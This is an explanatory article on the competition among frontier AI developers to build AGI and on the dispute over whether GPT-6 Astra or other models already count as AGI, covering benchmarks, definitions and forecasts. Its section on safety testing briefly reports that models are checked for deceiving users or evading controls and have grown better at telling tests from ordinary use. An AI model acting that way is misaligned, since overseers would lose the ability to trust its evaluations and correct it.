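# The race to artificial general intelligence among frontier developers, and the dispute over what would finish it

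## The companies, the race and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, though people dispute how much of that work it must do and how well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known of the companies trying to build it, and several Chinese companies are close behind. People in the field call them frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Their competition has been called "the AI race" for about a decade. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed that it was going too fast, and within weeks their companies were releasing new models again.

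### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 warning about an arms race, *Nanotechnology and International Security* by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper is mostly about machines that could copy themselves and then build weapons. Gubrud reckoned that a country one copying cycle behind its rival would face forces twice the size of its own. Gubrud also argued that advanced AI could produce the same instability without nanotechnology, because it would replace the tired, fallible and sometimes unwilling people who had limited the pace of weapons-building in the Cold War. Gubrud defined AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.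 They did not have to be conscious. Gubrud was describing a race between states, with industry in a supporting role.

The phrase did not catch on until other people came up with it independently. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broad, human-level AI with the provisional title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI". But as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that term implied that everyone else's work was "weak", and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind does have one. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book, Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), came out at the end of 2006.

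In the 1990s, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines passed for "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American. Musser complains that the meaning of "AGI" has slipped since then, partly because people confuse the range of tasks a system can attempt, or its generality, with how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, whereas the first large language models could attempt almost anything but did much of it badly. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every mental task, is high on both scales, and many people who now say "AGI" mean something closer to that.

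### How it became a company goal

Legg went on to co-found DeepMind with Demis Hassabis in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014 and later merged it with Google Brain, the in-house laboratory that had invented the transformer, the network design used in almost all of today's language models. The merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, still describes DeepMind's original purpose as building general AI systems.

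The purchase gave other people a reason to start. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to say that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, which Internal Tech Emails reproduced in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later, he wrote to Musk again and described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit that December.

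OpenAI and DeepMind competed for staff from the start. According to Fortune (2023), Musk and Hassabis each tried to recruit the researcher Ilya Sutskever, and Musk succeeded. In a message that appears in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Altman wrote that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" for everyone who had agreed to join OpenAI. The rivalry was also partly driven by fear. In a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes, Musk worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship".

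While training a program to play the video game Dota 2 in 2017, OpenAI's staff concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and told Musk in an email that there was reason to believe AGI "can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". A nonprofit could not easily raise that much. By the company's account, Musk demanded majority ownership and full control of a for-profit successor, did not get them, and left in February 2018. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm a year later. OpenAI (2024) published these emails to defend itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it may have chosen ones that helped its case, but the sums in them are clear.

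In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers who were worried about safety left to found Anthropic, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and found a mass market that nobody had been sure existed. Musk started xAI in March 2023; it is now part of SpaceX. Meta entered with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and Moonshot (Kimi) did the same. Latecomers have been helped by distillation, which means training a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, cites a DeepSeek model that reportedly cost about $10,000 to fine-tune this way, not counting the much larger cost of its original training. Because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it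 can help a developer catch up with the leader but cannot by itself put that developer ahead.

### How a developer makes and releases a model

The first long stage is pretraining. A developer gathers and filters an enormous amount of text, images and code, and the model learns by trying to predict it, adjusting the strength of its internal connections whenever it gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A developer in a hurry can save little time here because the speed of the chips limits the pace, except in the filtering beforehand, when a careful developer can remove material such as dangerous technical knowledge.

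The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Developers then refine it, partly by training it on good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. Much of the practical work of alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, happens at this stage. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. A developer in a hurry can stop before then, or settle for a specification that covers the model's capabilities better than its behaviour.

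Safety testing overlaps with this and continues after it. Testers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or evades controls. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). That is now a long time in this market. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. A model that waits that long may therefore face a newer rival on the day it comes out. Cutting the tests short is the most obvious way to save time. Outsiders also find such cuts hard to judge, because even full-length tests predict real behaviour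 imperfectly, and models have become better at distinguishing a test from ordinary use.

Developers' own staff often use a model before the public sees it. Anthropic's employees used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of its development and reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version, while OpenAI's researchers used their coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of its successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples and argues that companies should publish far more about such use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release. It matters for the race because a company's private use of its best model helps determine what it can sell next year, and how soon. Developers may be most tempted to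 rush at this stage, when outsiders are least able to notice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the possibility that internal models get less testing and run under fewer constraints than public ones, but concedes that this is speculative because outsiders cannot check.

Recursive self-improvement would also take hold through internal use. AI would do a growing share of the work of building its successors, which could then do more of the work on theirs. OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening, but that its agents already finish some research tasks that would take skilled people several days, Business Standard reported in September 2026. Anthropic told prospective investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, and that flaws could pass from one generation to the next, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists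 93 pages of risks*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concluded from the same filing that this kind of self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Developers can release a model in two steps, first to selected partners and then generally, through an app, paid access for other companies' software, or downloadable weights. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected partners, who used it to find and close security holes. A developer can save months by skipping the limited release or widening it early. It can still add safeguards to a hosted model or withdraw access afterwards, but nobody can recall open weights.

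### Who is at the front, and what they want

In early December 2026, the strongest models on public sale come from Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). None of the three has held the lead for long. Meta and xAI are still competing. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is a few months behind the best closed models and sells for about half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

The rivalry is most visible in the fight for customers. When Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. But rivals also supply one another with computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceX's AI arm, the home of xAI, on top of at least $110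 billion with Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Google is Anthropic's competitor, shareholder, supplier and reseller. Because these companies can profit from each other's growth while competing, "race" is a slightly misleading word even for the commercial contest.

When Anthropic listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, the company and some of its early investors sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion, the largest base offering on record. Seven technology companies, led by Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026), Anthropic plans to spend its share of the proceeds on computing and on hiring and keeping staff, among other things. The National put Anthropic's value at the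 end of the first day at about $1.75 trillion, counting shares promised but not yet issued, or $1.27 trillion without them. In 2024 the company was worth around $20 billion.

Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the figure a year earlier. It had also committed some $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The total is nearly ninety times what Sutskever once thought the hardware for AGI might cost. The comparison is rough, since much of this capacity will serve paying customers rather than research, and Anthropic could still cancel some of the contracts. But it suggests why developers now compete for investment itself, because a developer that cannot raise money on this scale will struggle to train the next model,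 however good its ideas.

Some of those involved believe that the first company to build AGI might gain power that nobody could later take away. Musk's fear of a dictatorship under DeepMind was one example. Coming second would be worth very little if they are right, but it would be an ordinary business setback if AGI turns out to be more like other technologies, with several suppliers and falling prices.

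### Three contests under one name

So far "the race" has meant competition between companies, but politicians more often mean competition between the United States and China. The two have been linked from early on. In July 2017, Musk forwarded his OpenAI colleagues an article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and suggested it might be another reason to change course. States have armies and export controls and can sign treaties, so a remedy that works between companies may fail between governments, or the reverse. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) treats AGI as a security problem among states, much as Gubrud did.

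The word "race" is also used for a contest between capability research, which makes models more powerful, and safety research, which tries to make them controllable and to check that they are. The same company often does both. In the September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked the industry to slow capability research so that safety research could catch up. A company can win the commercial race even if its safety research falls behind. The two races affect each other, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and if all the American developers slow down together, Chinese ones may gain.

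The companies in the race do not agree on what would finish it. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Amodei promised at the listing to work for a better industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time". *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, published by International Business Times that October, observed that none of the leading companies has defined what winning means. For some people the finish is a level of ability that a test could detect, and a few of them think AI has already reached it. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to economically valuable work. For others the finish is a lead so large that no rival could ever close it, and some people want the race to end by agreement before anyone gets that far. The dispute is over which of these would finish the race, and whether anyone should be trying to get there first.

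## The view that AGI has already been reached

On September 3, 2026, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." OpenAI was launching GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer programs much as a person does. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman had already suggested that people might come to see it as the arrival of AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train the model, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived." None of the developers has stopped work, but if Brockman and Huang are right, they have already done what OpenAI and DeepMind set out to do.

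### What OpenAI did and did not declare

Brockman hedged more than the headlines suggested. He told reporters that he would let readers decide whether Astra qualified as AGI (TNW, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported that he had once expected AGI to come in a single big moment, but now thought that it had come in bits and pieces and that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first example. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

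A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

OpenAI itself did not declare that it had reached AGI. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). So the claim was the personal opinion of OpenAI's president, and the company's main chip supplier repeated it without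 the qualifications.

### The argument from human standards

A more careful case had come seven months earlier from four academics at the University of California San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Their commentary in Nature, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), argued that the language models of the time were already generally intelligent by any reasonable standard.

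They start from the fact that we call ordinary people generally intelligent, so any requirement we set for a machine should be one that ordinary people meet. They therefore reject several popular requirements. General intelligence cannot require perfection or equal skill at everything, because nobody knows everything, even in their own specialty, and nobody can do every kind of mental work. It does not require a body either. As Erika Johnson explains in the university's account of the article, the four use the example of Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Nor do they think that stating falsehoods disqualifies the models, since people have false memories and biases too. The remaining requirements are breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance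 within them.

The rest of the argument concerns evidence. We cannot inspect another person's intelligence directly, so we infer it from what the person does, and we become more confident as the tasks get harder. Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence about machines into three tiers:

- At the level of the Turing test, a machine has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. In a separate San Diego experiment in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they did the real people.
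- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at academic olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and shows competent creative and practical reasoning.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They argued that the best models had reached the first two, and that a machine does not need to reach the third because almost no human does. They also complained that industry leaders add requirements such as perfect reliability and instant learning because those would make a product profitable. A developer needs such things to sell a replacement for an employee, but on this argument lacking them makes a system a worse product without making it less intelligent.

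The view predates the current models. In their 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was the first general-purpose electronic computer because people could program it to do almost anything. By that comparison, the 2023 models were already AGI, and later models improve on them as later computers improved on ENIAC.

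Philosophers and scientists have criticized the Nature article on several grounds. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that it treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. The objection has merit, because the terms have different histories. Gubrud's original definition of AGI, for example, was based on replacing people in industrial and military work. A model could reason as flexibly as an educated adult and still not meet that definition if it could not run a warehouse for a month.

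Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objected that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, so there is no need to infer intelligence as well. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the mechanism cannot fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. By the same reasoning, a complete account of the brain would seem to disprove human intelligence. People also understand how they train these models much better than they understand how a trained model solves a given problem. Bergen makes roughly this point when he says that we have built capable systems without understanding why we succeeded.

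An old thought experiment, raised again in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), is harder to dismiss. In it, an enormous look-up table holds a good answer to every question anyone might ask. The table would do all the tasks that an intelligent person does, yet few people would call it intelligent, so intelligence must involve more than doing the tasks. Defenders of the view can answer that no such table could exist in practice, and that setting problems whose answers nobody has written down would rule out anything like it.

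### New mathematics

Open mathematical problems are the clearest example, and the record has grown a great deal since the Nature article. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory. Astra had earlier helped to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for over a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. Astra also scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI, compared with 83.0 percent for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 87.8 percent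 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

These results reach well into the third tier, which the San Diego group thought unnecessary for AGI. They are therefore strong evidence of depth but weaker evidence of breadth. Developers can check mathematical answers automatically, which makes mathematics one of the easiest subjects to train a model on. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multistep business tasks across several programs. VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

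It is also unclear which system deserves the credit. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that abilities shown by several systems are not necessarily abilities of one. Someone who claims that AI in general has reached human level can count all of these results together, but Huang was crediting a particular model, so only that model's results can support his claim.

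### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores

The other main piece of evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to measure learning rather than knowledge. Run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, it is a collection of small two-dimensional puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things and seeing what changes, then plan a way to win.

The score depends on how efficiently the player does this. Before launching the test, the foundation watched about 500 members of the public play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it. A player who wins by trying everything will use far more moves and score badly. A score of 100 percent means winning all the games as efficiently as the baseline. This standard is demanding because the baseline excludes people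 who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard test software and 99.9 percent with a version adapted to OpenAI's models. The software, or "harness", connects the model to the game, and the two versions differ in what the model can remember.

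OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, while trying to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning between moves and summarised the record when it got too long. With those two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

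Astra's scores show how much this matters. "Effort" here is a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its memory intact than at the highest setting without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as a reason to distrust the higher score. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison, which had appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol got that score with the standard software, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent.

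But the higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do. The human players could remember their earlier thinking, and nobody would test a person's intelligence by erasing that memory after every move. OpenAI says its changes were not aimed at this test, and it uses the same settings in its products. The standard software is more useful for comparing developers, because it is the same for every model. With it, Astra still more than doubled the previous record of 30.2 percent, which Infobae attributes to Claude Opus 5. With the adapted software and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

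Critics also objected to how OpenAI reported the score. The draft it sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6 percent, while the published page gave 99.9 percent, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, saw this and other revisions as signs of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under slightly different conditions in search of the best result. The table suggests that OpenAI simply replaced the score at maximum effort with the slightly better one at high effort. That is still choosing the best run, but a difference of 1.3 points hardly affects the argument about AGI.

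ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of real life lacks. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and puzzle games can test only a few of those skills. It also expects a true AGI to solve the games with the standard software, which Astra did not do. That condition is debatable, for the reasons above, but the games would still be a limited test without it.

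### Claims without a threshold

Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a threshold that anyone could check. TNW links Brockman's claim to OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify how much smarter, or at what. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Huang defined AGI in March 2026 as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but did not mention this definition in September. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that this was "a hypothetical" until one existed.

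Both men also stood to gain financially from the claim. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and in the same post Huang announced that another 400,000 of its chips were on the way. Information Age noted that OpenAI was expected to list on the stock market. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that had built the data centre, who had just called its site in Texas "the birthplace of AGI". Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, accused Huang of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

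An interest of this kind is a good reason not to take someone's word for a claim, but it does not make the claim false. TNW makes the same point about Huang. Marcus has an interest too, because he has a bet on a list of ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The Nature article appeared long before Astra and does not depend on anything Huang or Brockman said. Their testimony adds very little to the case for AGI, and discounting it does not weaken the evidence from mathematics and games.

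Investors' expectations may be better evidence, because investors lose money when they are wrong. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg to look at real interest rates, which should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth that people expect. Those rates have climbed since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra barely moved them. This is decent evidence that investors do not expect explosive economic growth soon. It is weaker evidence about whether the models are intelligent, since the San Diego group's kind of AGI could exist for years before companies learned to make much use of it.

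Checking Astra against other people's definitions does not settle the matter either. The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and found that none is generally accepted. Some have never been tried on Astra, and others require a body, such as the Wozniak coffee test, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Marcus and Brundage would accept eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence, but one of the ten is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which few of the educated adults the list is meant to describe could do.

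The consultancy Forrester published criteria for AGI in August 2025 and later announced in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra met them. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. Astra wrote new programs to help itself through unfamiliar games, which is a fair example of building tools. But Forrester thinks Astra has reached only the first stage of AGI, which requires effective work only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, an odd standard for general intelligence. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. People who require AGI to match a well-educated adult's full range of abilities, or to finish paid freelance projects to a professional standard, find that current models still fall short.

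## The view that AGI is still ahead

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, think AGI is still a few years away, although they define it differently. Other researchers have tried to replace such judgments with measurements. Some give models the kinds of tests that psychologists give people, and others give them jobs that clients have already paid someone to do. Nearly all of these standards are stricter than the San Diego group's.

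### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can and I mean all". He includes the capabilities of the most creative people in history, such as inventing a new theory of physics as Einstein did or a new kind of art as Picasso did, and "physical intelligence" such as that of elite athletes. He gave this definition in Davos in January 2026, after an interviewer told him that Altman wished everyone would agree that AGI had already gone by. Hassabis disagreed, and objected to people using AGI as a marketing term. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) transcribes the exchange.

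This is almost the reverse of the San Diego group's reasoning, which starts from what ordinary people can do. Hassabis starts from the best that human brains have ever done, because Einstein's brain had the same basic design as everyone else's. No single person has ever met his standard, so it is an odd test of whether a machine is intelligent, but a reasonable test of whether people would still have any mental abilities that machines lack.

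In February, at a summit in New Delhi, he proposed an "Einstein test" (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Researchers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cutoff is necessary because current models' training data already includes the theory many times over, but it also makes the test hard to run fairly. A pass would be remarkable, but a failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, and the model might fail for lack of data rather than imagination. The trainers would also have to keep every trace of later physics out of the examples they used to refine the model.

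The new mathematics does not meet this definition either. Hassabis said in January that it did not matter how many of Paul Erdős's open problems AI solved, because coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than settling one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater achievement than those solutions were, but Riemann supplied the conjecture. Progress on physical tasks has been quick from a low base, though simulated handiwork is still a long way from elite sport. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

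Hassabis says he has never changed his definition of AGI, but he has shortened his forecast a lot. In December 2025 and January 2026, he expected AGI in five to ten years. In April he saw a "very good chance" of it within five years, and in May he said around 2030. Later in 2026 he said two to three years, adding, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Marcus, who shares the definition Hassabis gave in January, compared the January and May forecasts and preferred the slower one. He does not expect AGI this decade.

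Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes the change partly to progress with agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks without waiting for instructions. But in April Hassabis still listed continual learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency as unsolved, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*. heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* also quotes him as saying that today's AI has a "goldfish brain", because it can look something up without learning from it. His forecast of two to three years therefore assumes that researchers will soon solve several hard problems. Tom's Guide adds that he has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments, economists and the public pay attention, which is a reason to treat his dates as rough.

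### Levels of AGI and Legg's lower bar

Legg has long preferred a scale to a single threshold. He co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (2023) with Meredith Ringel Morris and other colleagues at Google DeepMind. They reviewed existing definitions, which IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists. Some required consciousness or a resemblance to the brain, and others required economically valuable work or the ability to learn new tasks. *Levels of AGI* instead proposes rating a system by how it compares with people across a wide range of mental tasks. An "emerging" AGI is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult at most tasks, and the "expert" and "virtuoso" levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging.

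With the scale, people can agree that a system has progressed without agreeing that it is AGI. But someone must first choose the tasks and measure how well skilled adults do them, which the paper leaves for future work.

Legg now uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the mental tasks most people can typically do. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including the ability to create new scientific theories and symphonies, so it is close to what Hassabis calls AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes Legg's test for minimal AGI. A system would first have to pass a large collection of typical human tasks. Teams with access to every detail of the system would then spend months looking for weak points, and it would pass only if they found none.

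The search is the better half of this test, because a developer cannot train a model for questions that nobody has written yet. But a weakness should count only where typical people would do better, since a determined team could find weak points in any person within an afternoon, using optical illusions or long lists of numbers.

In September 2026 Legg called it premature to say anyone had achieved AGI, and said he was still "comfortable" with a 50 percent chance of the minimal kind by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On November 25 he raised this to a provisional 65 percent chance before 2028, Digg reported. His date is close to Hassabis's, but it refers to a less demanding kind of AGI. In December 2025 Legg expected full AGI to follow the minimal kind by three to six years, which puts it in the early 2030s.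 Hassabis expects something equally demanding several years sooner, by 2028 or 2029.

### Scoring a model like a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", a standard somewhere between minimal and full AGI. Its 33 authors, who include Marcus, AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wanted a definition that would produce a numerical score.

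The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. For over a century, psychologists have given people many tests, looked at which scores tend to rise and fall together, and treated each cluster of scores as an ability. The theory arranges these abilities in layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow ones such as induction at the bottom.

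Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10 points, divided among narrower skills. For example, 4 of the 10 points for retrieving memories depend on not making things up. A system has to score all 100 points to count as AGI. The tasks are often easy for people. To test whether a model can store new memories, an examiner might ask it to summarise the end of a story it read the day before. People grade the answers by hand and may use whatever tests are best at the time.

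| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

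The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total score of 58. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so newer models have no official scores. GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly score higher on reasoning, but it is less clear that it would score much higher on storing memories, since it loses what it learns when a session ends.

Developers have found ways around this, such as having a model reread a huge amount of text each time it answers or search a database of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks where experience builds up over weeks. One example is the software that raised Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games by keeping and summarising its reasoning. It worked very well for short games, but the tests of paid work below are better evidence of whether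 it would be enough for a month of office work.

### How much a zero should count

Suppose a system scores 90 percent on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 81 percent, which sounds close to AGI. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores, is zero because one score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that it can mislead. They write that a system with a total of 90 percent and no long-term memory would have a form of "amnesia".

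Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability everywhere, so brilliance at mathematics should not make up for a missing memory. The proposed remedy uses a family of averages called generalized means. If the ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, each between 0 and 1, the formula is:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

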